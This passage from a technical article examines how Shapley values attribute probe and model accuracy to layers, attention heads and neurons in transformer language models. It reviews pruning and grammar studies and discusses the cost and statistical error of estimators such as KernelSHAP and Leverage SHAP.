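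Learned weights are also hard to interpret as shares of credit. Let $h_0$ be the embedding, $u_k$ the update that layer *k* adds, and $a_l$ the probe's weight on the output of layer *l*. The output of layer *l* is $h_0$ plus the first *l* updates, so the weighted sum is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L}a_lh_l=\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{L}a_l\Big)h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{l=k}^{L}a_l\Big)u_k$$

The probe's weight on an update is therefore the sum of its weights on that layer and all later ones. If the probe gives each of four layers a weight of 0.25, the first update has a total weight of 1 and the fourth has 0.25. If it gives layer 4 all the weight, each of the four updates has a total weight of 1. The probe can therefore put a large weight on layer 4 even when layer 1 contributed most of the information the probe uses. The equation is exact for networks that rescale vectors only before a layer's calculations.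 BERT rescales them after each update, so the equation is an approximation for BERT.

The weights have other problems as a measure of contribution. Doubling a layer's vectors while halving its weight leaves the probe's output unchanged. If two layers have nearly the same vectors, training can move weight from one to the other with little effect on accuracy. Many probes also force the weights to be positive and to sum to 1, so the weights look like shares even if the probe does no better than chance.

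### Switching off parts of the network

In the other design, the researcher ablates heads or layers during the forward pass and reads the probe's input afterwards. Suppose the four-layer network can't do anything useful without layer 1, so probe accuracy falls to chance when that layer is missing. Accuracy is 20 points above chance with layer 1 alone, and 40 points above chance with layer 1 and at least one other layer.

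Layer 1 then has a Shapley value of 35, and the other three layers have 1.7 each. When the players were layer outputs, layer 1 had the lowest value, 5. Both results can be correct for the same network because the later outputs are the most useful for the probe to read, but the whole network depends on the first layer.

For attention heads, researchers usually multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$, which is 1 if the head is in the coalition and 0 if it is not. A layer with $N_h$ heads then outputs

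$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x,q)=\sum_{h=1}^{N_h}G_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x,q)$$

The position of the probe determines which heads can get credit. If a probe reads layer 6 of BERT, the 72 heads in layers 7 to 12 can't affect its input, so they are null players. If the probe reads the last layer, all 144 heads can get credit, and the two sets of values are not comparable.

In the empty coalition, all the heads are switched off, so no information can move between tokens and the vector of "read" can depend only on the word itself and its position. If the researcher retrains the probe for each coalition, the heads' Shapley values therefore add up to roughly the accuracy gained from context. The sum is only approximate because a head can also attend to its own token and change its vector. With a fixed probe, the sum also includes the accuracy lost because the probe was not trained on vectors from a network without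 attention.

### From image filters to attention heads

Ghorbani and Zou introduced Shapley values for a network's internal parts in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). The players included the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and the payoff was the classifier's own performance rather than a probe's. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

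AIhub's *Are sixteen heads really better than one* (2020) describes a simpler experiment on attention heads by Michel and colleagues. They fine-tuned a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then removed each head on its own. Very few of these removals had any effect. This leave-one-out measurement can't distinguish a useless head from one that other heads can replace.

Held and Yang (2023), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied Ghorbani and Zou's method to attention heads to find those that help in some languages but do harm in others. They fine-tuned all of XLM-RoBERTa's weights, using only English data, for part-of-speech tagging and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They computed a separate set of Shapley values for each language. The payoff was accuracy on 512 development examples in that language, minus the accuracy with all heads off.

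For the sentence task, the examples were translations of each other, so differences between languages could not come from differences in content. The heads' Shapley values were highly correlated across languages, with Swahili as the main exception. The fifth head in layer six had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. Swahili had the least pre-training data of the 15, so Held and Yang leave open whether the difference comes from the language itself or from how little of it the model had seen.

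They then removed every head whose value was reliably negative, without further training. On the sentence task, this removed four to nine heads per language and raised test accuracy by 1.59 points on average. The gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. Removing the same number of heads by a gradient-based ranking gave a significant gain in only three languages, and removing random heads caused a significant loss in every language except Swahili. The gradient method ranks heads by how strongly the loss responds to them, so it can't separate harmful heads from helpful ones.

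The results for tagging were more mixed. Seven of the 13 languages had no reliably negative heads, so their accuracy did not change. Chinese had the largest gain, from 50.2% to 62.6% after removing 18 heads. But removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3% on average, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend on choosing the heads by their Shapley values.

Held and Yang argue that a negative Shapley value is a sound indicator that removing a head will improve performance. Their results support this in practice, but the Shapley axioms do not guarantee it. Suppose a network has two heads, and adding the first lowers accuracy by 10 points when the second is absent but raises it by 4 points when the second is present. The first head's Shapley value is −3, yet removing it from the full network lowers accuracy by 4 points. Their sampling reduces this risk because it skips coalitions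 with fewer than half of the heads, so the estimates mostly describe heads in a nearly complete network.

### Grammar in BERT and RoBERTa

Fekete and Bjerva used the same method to ask whether related grammatical constructions depend on the same heads. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which each have 144 heads. Their data came from BLiMP, an English dataset of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". It has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 constructions, which are grouped into 13 categories.

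Fekete and Bjerva trained a classifier to choose which of two sentences was grammatical. They shuffled the pairs within each construction so that the two sentences usually differed in their other words as well, to stop the classifier from relying on surface differences. They merged 800 pairs per construction into one training set and used another 100 per construction for development. They calculated each construction's Shapley values on its remaining 100 pairs, with accuracy as the payoff.

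Each construction therefore had a list of 144 values, one for each head. Fekete and Bjerva scaled these lists and sorted the constructions into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar lists of numbers. Six clusters largely corresponded between the two models:

- words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context
- limits on moving question words, known as island effects
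- quantifiers such as "at most"
- binding, which covers reflexives such as "himself"
- filler-gap dependencies, where a word such as "who" stands far from the place where one would interpret it
- the choice between a question word and "that"

Many clusters make linguistic sense even when they cross BLiMP's categories. In both models, most of the binding constructions fall in one cluster, which in RoBERTa also includes gender agreement between a reflexive and its noun. Another RoBERTa cluster contains all eight constructions on determiner-noun agreement and three on subject-verb agreement. Every construction in this cluster except a transitive one depends on singular and plural forms.

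The clusters are less stable for BERT than for RoBERTa. Fekete and Bjerva repeated the clustering 100 times and measured purity, which is 1 when two clusterings match perfectly.

| Compared with | BERT's reported clusters | RoBERTa's reported clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated clustering of BERT's values | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| Repeated clustering of RoBERTa's values | 0.530 | 0.765 |
| Random clusters | 0.277 | 0.285 |

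All the real clusterings are far more alike than chance would predict. But repeated runs on BERT's values matched its reported clusters only about half the time, slightly less often than RoBERTa's clusters matched them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that independent runs do not differ significantly. One of BERT's clusters contains 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine categories. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that RoBERTa separates constructions better because it had far more pre-training data.

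### Pruning within and across clusters

To test the clusters, Fekete and Bjerva switched off the ten heads (about 7% of the total) with the highest Shapley values for one construction and measured accuracy on every construction. If constructions in a cluster share a set of heads, accuracy should fall more on constructions in the same cluster than on others. They report this comparison only for BERT, so it gives no evidence about RoBERTa.

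The table shows their significance tests for the six BERT clusters that resemble RoBERTa's. A negative *t* means accuracy fell more when the removed heads came from a construction in the same cluster.

| BERT cluster | *t* | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever" and similar words | −4.81 | 0.00001 |
| Binding | −8.72 | 8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| Filler-gap | −4.89 | 0.000003 |
| Quantifiers | −2.05 | 0.11 |
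| Question word or "that" | −1.86 | 0.16 |
| Island effects | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Three of the six clusters pass the test. Two of the others contain only two constructions each, so they offer little data. In the third, island effects, pruning heads from within the cluster did slightly less damage than pruning heads from outside it. There may be too many relevant heads for pruning ten to matter. Only two of 125 random clusters showed a significant difference, so the three passes are unlikely to be due to chance.

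The test is partly circular. Constructions are clustered by the similarity of their Shapley values, so within a cluster their top ten heads tend to overlap, and removing one construction's top heads also removes many of its neighbours'. A larger drop within the cluster shows that the Shapley values predict the effects of pruning, but it isn't independent evidence that the clusters correspond to parts of grammar. Random clusters can't control for this overlap because their members don't have similar Shapley values.

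The comparison within clusters also seems to include the effect of pruning each construction's top heads on that same construction. Fekete and Bjerva state that a cluster of two constructions gives four data points, which matches applying both masks to both constructions. Half of the data in those clusters therefore comes from pruning a construction's own heads. The training, development and attribution sets use all 1,000 pairs, so none were left for the pruning test. If the test reused the pairs that determined a construction's head ranking, it would exaggerate the damage that pruning those heads does to that construction.

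A stricter test would choose the heads using some sentence pairs, measure the damage on others, and leave out each construction's own heads. It would also group constructions by BLiMP category instead of by cluster, since linguists defined the categories without looking at the model. Constructions in the same category share sentence templates as well as grammar, so a fair comparison would also need constructions from different categories that have similar templates.

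Fekete and Bjerva conclude from the differences that they found most of the heads in each construction's subnetwork, but the test can't establish this. If removing ten heads does great damage, those heads are necessary, but the others may be necessary too. Keeping only the top ten heads and switching off the other 134 would test whether those ten are enough.

### What the adapters change

Fekete and Bjerva trained the classifier together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), so it is not a probe on a frozen network. The adapters add a small trainable correction to the network's weight matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Fekete and Bjerva chose adapters over full fine-tuning, which Held and Yang had used, because they expected adapters to emphasise information the network already had instead of reshaping it.

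The study does not test that expectation, though it is reasonable. Training the adapters on 53,600 pairs could have caused some heads to carry information about grammaticality that they did not carry before, so a head with a high Shapley value may have acquired its role from the task. The concern that a probe can learn the task by itself therefore applies inside the network too, where limiting the size of the classifier does not address it.

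The usual probing controls also need changes. A researcher who ran a control task with random labels would have to train the adapters on those labels too and calculate a separate set of Shapley values. A more direct check would be to freeze BERT, train only the classifier, and calculate the values again. If the ranking of heads stayed the same, the adapters would have little effect on it. A large change would mean that the values describe the adapted network rather than what BERT learned in pre-training.

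Even if the network were frozen, another uncertainty would remain, because the gates replace a head's output with zero. As Fekete and Bjerva acknowledge, the network was not trained with such zeros, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the unusual input to later layers. A fixed classifier may also fail on a shifted vector that still contains the answer. One could check for this by retraining the classifier after switching off the top ten heads. If accuracy recovered, the information would have survived in the other heads, and the original classifier would have been unable to read it.

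### Layers in larger language models

The same approach works for layers. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, treated each layer's attention sublayer and feed-forward sublayer as separate players. The feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. Mixtral replaces it with a mixture-of-experts sublayer, which sends each token through only some of its components. To remove a sublayer, they passed its input on unchanged. The payoff was the model's own accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tasks, rather than a probe's accuracy.

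The table gives the share of the total Shapley value that belongs to the three sublayers with the highest values, and the share any three would have if all sublayers were equal. The last two columns show the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from removing one sublayer.

| Model | Top three | Any three if equal | Loss without one of the top three | Loss without one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
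| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 4.7% | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 1.9% | 36.7 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 4.7% | 23.5 | 1.3 |

In all three models, the highest-ranked sublayers are close to the input and include both sublayers of the first layer. Zhang and colleagues call them cornerstone layers. Removing one usually reduces the Llama models to random guessing, while Mixtral stays above chance on five of the six tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these sublayers turn the embeddings into a form that all later layers depend on, and that the other sublayers have overlapping functions.

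The agreement between the Shapley values and the single removals is weaker confirmation than it appears. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues never removed more than four sublayers at once, and always neighbouring ones. Their values are therefore averages over nearly complete networks and resemble leave-one-out scores. They say this inflates the values but preserves their order. But the order could change if two distant sublayers do the same job, because the sampling never removes both and each would look unimportant. Leave-one-out made layers A and B look unimportant in the same way in the three-layer example.

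Even neighbouring sublayers show some sign of redundancy. Multiplying the average losses by the number of sublayers suggests that the top three account for about 45% of the total leave-one-out score in each model, more than their share of the Shapley values. The other sublayers may gain Shapley credit because they matter more when a neighbour that could replace them is missing. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over tasks.

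These results show that layer ablation can mislead when used with a probe. Removing the first attention sublayer of Llama 3 would probably ruin the accuracy of a probe at a later layer for tense, number or almost any other property, because the probe needs a working network. The sublayer would therefore get a high Shapley value for each property, whether or not it computes that property.

### Neuron values summed by layer

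Removing many combinations of layers from a large model takes a lot of computation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DFAMS*, estimated Shapley values from derivatives instead. Their system sends each user's question to the most suitable of several document collections. They prompted a language model to choose the right collection, and used its loss on these prompts to find the neurons that mattered for the choice.

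The estimate approximates the loss near the complete network by a quadratic function. Let $\theta_j$ be the quantity that removal sets to zero, $g_j$ the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and $H_{jk}$ the second derivatives. If the payoff is the reduction in loss, the Shapley value under this approximation is

$$\phi_j\approx-g_j\theta_j+\frac{1}{2}H_{jj}\theta_j^2+\frac{1}{2}\theta_j\sum_{k\neq j}H_{jk}\theta_k$$

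The first two terms give the increase in loss from removing *j* alone. The last term covers its interactions with other neurons, with a factor of one half because any given other neuron joins after *j* in half of the orders. Yang and colleagues write the second-order terms with minus signs and extra weights, so their formula matches this one only if the weights equal −1.

They choose layers by adding up the neurons' values within each layer. In general, the sum of several players' values differs from their value as a single player, as with layers A and B earlier. Here the two are equal because a quadratic function has no interactions among three or more neurons. In the three-layer example, the interaction among all three layers caused the whole gap between 33.3 and 35.

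A greater concern is the approximation itself, which uses derivatives at the complete network to predict the effect of removing neurons. It works best for small changes. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues found after removing a single early sublayer is a large change, which a quadratic estimate could easily miss.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons carry readable information. They chose groups of neurons with high values in the highest-ranked layers, 2,000 activations in total, and compared them with 2,000 random activations and with a full layer of 3,584. The language model stayed frozen. The table shows how accurately each set identified the right collection on two datasets, one from Wikipedia and one medical.

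| Activations | Wikipedia, used directly | Medical, used directly | Wikipedia, trained readout | Medical, trained readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.2% | 42.9% | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| Full layer | 64.1% | 52.7% | 82.4% | 68.4% |
| Selected | 67.7% | 54.7% | 85.0% | 71.8% |

With the trained readout, a small network that serves as a probe, the advantage over random activations shrinks from 14.6 to 3.5 points on Wikipedia and from 11.8 to 5.3 on the medical data. A trained readout can evidently recover much of the information from random activations too, as in the hidden-state experiments of Derogar Odolou and colleagues. The values therefore helped to pick informative neurons, but a high value does not mean that the information is absent elsewhere. The comparison also tests the choice of layers and the choice of neurons within them together, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of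 the layer values.

### Comparing several properties

By using several probes on the same ablated network, a researcher can distinguish layers that matter for every property from layers that matter for only one. Dixit and colleagues do something similar with a network's own outputs. They ablate combinations of units, record all the outputs each time, and use the same runs to calculate separate Shapley values for each output. A researcher could replace those outputs with probes for tense, number and sentiment. If the probes are fixed, each coalition needs only one pass through the network per sentence, however many properties the researcher compares.

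Shapley values are additive, so the difference between a layer's values for two probes is its Shapley value for the difference between the probes' payoffs. Suppose the first layer has a value of 35 points for tense and 34 for number, and a middle layer has 6 for tense and 1 for number. The middle layer is the better place to look for processing specific to tense, because its values differ by 5 points and the first layer's differ by only 1. The first layer has a much higher value for tense, but most of that value is common to both properties. The comparison requires sentences labeled for both properties. It also requires probes of similar accuracy, because a more accurate probe has more credit to divide among the layers.

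## The cost and error of estimating Shapley values

An exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every coalition, and each added player doubles the number of coalitions. A study with nine or twelve players can evaluate them all, but a study of attention heads or neurons has to estimate the values from a sample. Some published shortcuts estimate a different quantity.

### Counting the coalitions

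| Players | Number | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Positions around a target word | 9 | 512 |
| Layers of BERT | 12 | 4,096 |
| Sublayers of Llama 3 8B | 64 | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Attention heads of BERT | 144 | 2.2 × 10<sup>43</sup> |
| Hidden dimensions of BERT | 768 | 1.6 × 10<sup>231</sup> |

At a billion coalitions per second, the 144 heads would take about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> years.

These counts are for a single task. Acs and colleagues had 247 tasks with 512 coalitions each, which required 126,464 evaluations per model, and as many training runs if they trained a separate probe for each coalition. They ran each coalition only once per task because using ten seeds, as in their other experiments, would have required over 1.2 million evaluations per model.

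Retraining the probe also requires more runs of the network. With a fixed probe, one task needs activations for 200 test sentences under each of 512 masks, or about 100,000 runs. A retrained probe also needs activations for the 2,000 training and 200 development sentences under every mask, which brings the total to about 1.2 million.

### Sampling random orders

The usual estimator draws *m* random orders, evaluates the payoff as each player joins, and averages each player's credits over those orders instead of all *n*! of them. The estimate is unbiased. The credits within one order always add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders the researcher draws. If a player's marginal contributions have standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across orders, the standard error of its estimated value is

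$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose the payoff is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, a head's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the researcher wants an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Then *m* must be about (1.96 × 0.05 / 0.01)², or roughly 100 orders. With 144 heads, that takes about 14,300 evaluations.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that does not depend on the standard deviation. It assumes only that contributions lie in a known range, here from −1 to 1, and requires

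$$m\ge\frac{2^2\,\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 74{,}000$$

The number is so large because the inequality allows for contributions that jump between −1 and 1. The smaller number depends on a standard deviation that the researcher has to estimate from the same sample, and that estimate can be far too low. If a head adds 50 points in one coalition out of 500 and nothing in the others, 100 orders will miss its effect 82% of the time, and the estimated standard deviation will be zero.

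Both calculations are for one player. With 144 heads and a 95% interval for each, about seven true values will fall outside their intervals by chance. Keeping all 144 estimates within one point of their true values with 95% confidence takes about 320 orders if the standard deviation is 0.05 for every head.

Sampling is a poor choice for small games. In the three-layer example, layer A's contributions range from 0 to 40 points, with a standard deviation of 17. Estimating its Shapley value with an error of one point would take about 1,100 random orders, but there are only six different orders, and eight payoffs give the exact answer. With nine positions, exact values take 512 evaluations, which is enough for only 64 random orders.

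### Stopping once the sign is clear

Held and Yang only needed to know which heads were harmful, so they did not estimate every value equally well. After *t* sampled contributions with mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, they used the empirical Bernstein bound, which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true mean $\mu$ satisfies

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le\sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

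*R* is the width of the range of possible contributions. Held and Yang stopped sampling a head once the lower end of this interval was above zero, and pruned a head only if the upper end was below zero. Fekete and Bjerva stopped as soon as the interval was entirely above or entirely below zero. Both studies set *R* = 1 and *δ* = 0.1.

With these settings, ln(3/*δ*) is 3.4. For a head whose contributions have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval first excludes zero after about 1,200 samples. The first term of the bound is then 0.0015 and the second, which depends on the range, is 0.0085. Nearly all the samples are needed to shrink the second term. An ordinary 95% normal interval would exclude zero after about 16 samples.

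Held and Yang justify *R* = 1 by noting that the model's worst-case performance is zero. Accuracy therefore lies between 0 and 1, but a contribution is a difference between two accuracies, so it can range from −1 to 1, a width of 2. With *R* = 2, the same head would need about 2,300 samples.

Fekete and Bjerva's task offers a better argument for *R* = 1. Their classifier chooses between two sentences, so if its accuracy never falls below 50%, no contribution can be larger than 0.5 in either direction, and the range is at most 1. On Held and Yang's three-way sentence task, chance is about 33% and the unpruned model reached 84% in English, so the range is almost exactly 1 if accuracy stays between those figures. But accuracy on a small sample can fall below chance, and tagging has no comparable lower limit. The stated confidence does not follow from the argument given for it, though setting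 *R* = 1 is probably harmless in practice because the bound is so cautious.

The bound also assumes that the number of samples is fixed in advance. Checking it after every sample and stopping at the first success makes a false result more likely, and doing so for 144 heads increases the risk further. Held and Yang report that three separate runs found the same set of negative heads, which is direct evidence that their procedure is stable.

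The rule requires the most samples for the heads that matter least. If the mean contribution is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the required number of samples rises from 1,200 to about 17,000. A head whose true value is zero may never meet the condition, so researchers also need to set a maximum number of samples. The sign of each value is enough for pruning, but Fekete and Bjerva clustered constructions by the sizes of the values, which the rule does not estimate to any set precision.

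### Leaving out the small coalitions

Held and Yang used a second shortcut, truncation. They removed heads one at a time in a random order and stopped once fewer than half remained. They chose this cutoff to favour the effect of a head when most of the network is present.

Truncation changes the values of heads that interact. Suppose two of 144 heads carry the same information, and either one is enough to add 10 points. Each has a Shapley value of 5, because it is added before the other in half of all orders. In coalitions that contain at least half of the heads, the other is absent only a quarter of the time on average, so each head's truncated value is about 2.5. If both heads were needed to add the 10 points, their Shapley values would still be 5 each, but their truncated values would be about 7.5. Truncation understates the values of redundant heads and overstates those of complementary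 ones, and the values no longer add up to the total payoff.

Truncation may not save much computation either. A truncated order takes half as many evaluations, but it also yields contributions for only half of the heads. If the researcher leaves the skipped contributions out of the average, the number of evaluations per recorded contribution stays the same. Truncation then saves computation only if contributions vary less when the network is nearly complete.

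Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of coalitions much further by removing only blocks of up to four neighbouring sublayers, reasoning that distant sublayers interact weakly. For the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B, this leaves about 250 coalitions instead of 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

The result differs from the Shapley value as defined, which gives every coalition size the same total weight. The sizes that Zhang and colleagues sampled carry 4/64 of that weight, about 6%, and they covered few of the coalitions of those sizes. For example, when three other sublayers are missing along with the one under study, there are 39,711 possible trios, and at most four of them form an unbroken block with it. The reported percentages are shares of the sum of these scores, and that sum need not equal the model's accuracy above chance.

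Zhang and colleagues did not test their claim that leaving out contributions preserves the ranking. They argue that a model missing many layers performs at chance, so the omitted contributions are all close to zero. If that were true, leaving them out would multiply every value by roughly the same factor. But in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed 12 of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, which is 24 of its 64 sublayers, and the model still answered 64.7% of the questions in PIQA correctly. Zhang and colleagues also used PIQA, a two-choice test on which chance is 50%. Ding and colleagues chose the layers that seemed to matter least, so removing 24 sublayers at random would do more damage, but their result is still evidence that contributions do not all vanish after the fourth removal.

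Ding and colleagues also varied the sizes of the coalitions they sampled, which tests more directly whether a ranking stays the same when the sampling changes. The table shows which layers of Llama 2 7B had the lowest estimated values. The last column gives the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, after removing the twelve lowest-ranked layers.

| Layers kept in the sampled coalitions, out of 32 | Three lowest-ranked layers | Perplexity on WikiText2 |
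|---|---|---|
| 30, 27, 24, 21 or 18 | 21, 23, 11 | 38.1 |
| 30, 27, 24, 21 or 10 | 11, 24, 12 | 48.7 |
| 30, 27, 14, 12 or 10 | 11, 12, 23 | 55.6 |
| 30, 16, 14, 12 or 10 | 6, 14, 20 | 74.4 |
| Left to chance | 19, 8, 16 | 115.6 |

The first and fourth rows have no layer in common. Part of the difference may be noise, since perplexity is so bad in small coalitions that the payoff hardly distinguishes them. Large coalitions are clearly better for choosing twelve layers to remove. But the table also shows that a ranking can depend on which coalition sizes the estimator includes, so researchers who use only large coalitions for attribution should say that they are measuring contributions to a nearly complete network.

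### KernelSHAP as a regression

When players join in a random order, each payoff helps to estimate the values of only two players, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP uses every payoff to estimate all the values at once. It looks for numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ whose sums over coalitions come as close as possible to the payoffs:

$$\min_x\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Big(\sum_{i\in S}x_i-\big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\big]\Big)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

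The numbers must also satisfy efficiency, so that $\sum_i x_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. With every coalition in the sum, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

The three-layer example confirms this. With three players, *w* is 1/6 for coalitions of one and of two, so all six payoffs count equally. A and B must get the same number *a*, and efficiency leaves 40 − 2*a* for C. The sum of squared errors is then

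$$2(a-30)^2+(40-2a)^2+(2a-30)^2+2a^2$$

This is smallest at *a* = 16.7, which leaves 6.7 for C, as before. The fit is poor because no set of fixed contributions can reproduce payoffs in which players interact. For example, it predicts 16.7 points for layer A alone, where the actual payoff is 30.

With many players, KernelSHAP solves the regression on a sample of coalitions, drawing each one with probability proportional to *w*. This favours very small and very large coalitions. For 144 heads, about 18% of the draws have exactly one head present or exactly one absent. The version in the widely used SHAP software also draws each coalition together with its complement, so that every player is present in exactly half of the sample. If the budget covers all coalitions of a given size, it includes them all instead of drawing at random.

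Fitting the regression to a sample introduces a small bias, unlike averaging over random orders. Covert and Lee derived an unbiased version in 2021 but found that it performed worse, evidently because its estimates varied more.

### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a rule of thumb. A more principled choice for regression is to sample by leverage score, which measures how much a single observation can influence the fit. Calculating the scores directly would require listing all 2<sup>n</sup> coalitions, but Musco and Witter proved that for this regression a coalition's score depends only on its size and is proportional to $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. Sampling by leverage score therefore means picking a size uniformly from 1 to *n* − 1, then a random coalition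 of that size. With 144 heads, the share of draws with exactly one head present or exactly one absent falls from 18% under KernelSHAP to 1.4%.

The Leverage SHAP method had, on average, about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in tests on the features of eight datasets, rather than on probes. Its advantage was largest when there were few evaluations per player and when the payoffs were noisy, and both conditions are common in probing.

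Musco and Witter also proved that the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of players. The guarantee limits the percentage by which the estimated fit's error can exceed that of the best possible fit. If the players do not interact, the best fit has no error, so the estimate is exact. The guarantee weakens as they interact more, so a network with many redundant layers needs more evaluations than you would expect from the number of players alone.

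A regression can also support random sampling instead of replacing it, the approach behind *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025). Suppose *f* is a fitted approximation to the payoff, simple enough for exact Shapley values. By additivity,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

Only the second term needs sampling, and it varies little if *f* is close to *v*. If the approximation reduces the standard deviation of a head's contributions from 0.05 to 0.01, the researcher needs 25 times fewer orders for the same standard error. A bad approximation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the coalitions used to fit *f* are not reused to correct it.

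Ding and colleagues used an approximation without correcting its errors. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 7B with 8,000 different sets of layers, then trained a small network to predict the result from which layers were present. This surrogate estimated the payoff for another 80,000 sets. The measurements and the predictions each took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. Ding and colleagues put the time without a surrogate at 320 hours in their text and 160 in their table. The lower figure matches their measured speed if each of the 80,000 contributions per layer requires two evaluations.

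That comparison overstates the surrogate's advantage, because nobody needs 80,000 contributions per layer. The 8,000 real evaluations would have been enough for 250 random orders of the 32 layers. If contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, those orders give a standard error of 0.003 in the same 15 minutes, without training a surrogate. A surrogate is more useful when one evaluation takes minutes instead of a tenth of a second, as it may when every coalition needs a new probe.

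The surrogate's accuracy also depends heavily on whether the coalitions are similar in size to those used in training. It explained about 94% of the variance in the payoff on new coalitions of the same sizes, but only 25% when three of the five sizes were well below those in training. Even the 94% may overstate how well it predicts the effects of individual layers, since much of the variance probably comes from the number of layers present, which is easy to learn. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the remaining error is about 0.06. The average contribution of one layer is only about 0.03, because a payoff that cannot exceed 1 is divided among 32 layers. Averaging over thousands of coalitions removes random errors, but not a consistent error about one layer.

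### What has no exact shortcut

Shapley values for some payoffs can be computed without sampling. For a linear probe's logit with interventional removal, the formula given earlier takes one subtraction and one multiplication per input, even with thousands of inputs. That formula doesn't carry over to the probability, because the probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2020) proves that calculating exact SHAP values for the probability output of a logistic regression is #P-hard, even if all the inputs are independent. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Every known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time in the worst case, and a fast one almost certainly doesn't exist. The result extends to neural networks, because a single neuron can be a logistic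 regression.

The expected probability is hard to compute because it depends on the whole distribution of the inputs' weighted sum, while the expected logit depends only on the inputs' means. If the inputs are independent coin flips and the weights are large, the probability is close to 0 or 1 for almost every combination of inputs. Its mean is then close to the fraction of combinations whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and counting those combinations is a standard hard problem.

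The theorem is about computing exact values in the worst case, and does not rule out good estimates. Sampling random orders gives an error of one percentage point with a modest amount of computation, whatever the model. But Musco and Witter note that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed proportion of their true size is NP-hard in general. This requires distinguishing a value of exactly zero from a tiny one, which someone ranking heads by accuracy points rarely needs to do.

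### Errors that more coalitions do not reduce

Acs and colleagues evaluated all 512 coalitions, so their Shapley values have no sampling error from the choice of coalitions. The values still depend on which 200 sentences are in the test set. A probe that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/200}$, or 2.1 percentage points. If the context and target together add 51 points on a task, that is about 4% of the gain.

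Comparisons between coalitions are somewhat more precise, because both coalitions are tested on the same sentences. Suppose adding a player corrects 5% of the predictions and spoils 2%. The player's marginal contribution is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The standard error would be about 3.0 points if each coalition had its own test set.

A player's Shapley value for accuracy is an average over the test sentences, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the single-sentence values divided by the square root of the number of sentences. If the standard deviation is 0.28, the standard error with 200 sentences is 2 percentage points. If sampling 100 random orders has an error of 0.5 points, the combined error is 2.06 points. Using 10,000 orders reduces it to 2.00, a 3% improvement for a hundred times more computation. Researchers can measure the error from the test sentences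 by storing the prediction for each sentence and recalculating the values on resampled test sets, without running the network again.

Fekete and Bjerva had only 100 sentence pairs for each construction. If the heads together add 40 points of accuracy, the average head adds 0.28 points. A head whose single-pair values have a standard deviation of 5 points then has a standard error of 0.5 points, which is larger than the average value. The Bernstein bound does not include this error, so it can show that a head's value is positive for these 100 pairs, but not for other examples of the same construction. Held and Yang's three matching runs have the same limitation if they shared one set of 512 examples.

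The probe's random seed also adds noise, and its effect depends on whether each coalition has its own probe. When it does, the noise differs between coalitions and partly averages out. If the noise in each payoff has a standard deviation of 1 point, a Shapley value calculated from all 512 coalitions of nine players has a standard error of 0.24 points. About 84% of the variance of that estimate comes from four coalitions: the empty one, the player alone, all the other players, and the full set. Across all nine players, there are 20 such coalitions. Training probes for those 20 with ten seeds instead of one takes 180 extra runs per task and halves the error, whereas using ten seeds for all 512 takes 4,608 extra runs and cuts it to about a third.

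When the probe is fixed, the same random variation from training affects every coalition, so it does not average out across them. This makes it more important to compare Shapley values from several training seeds.

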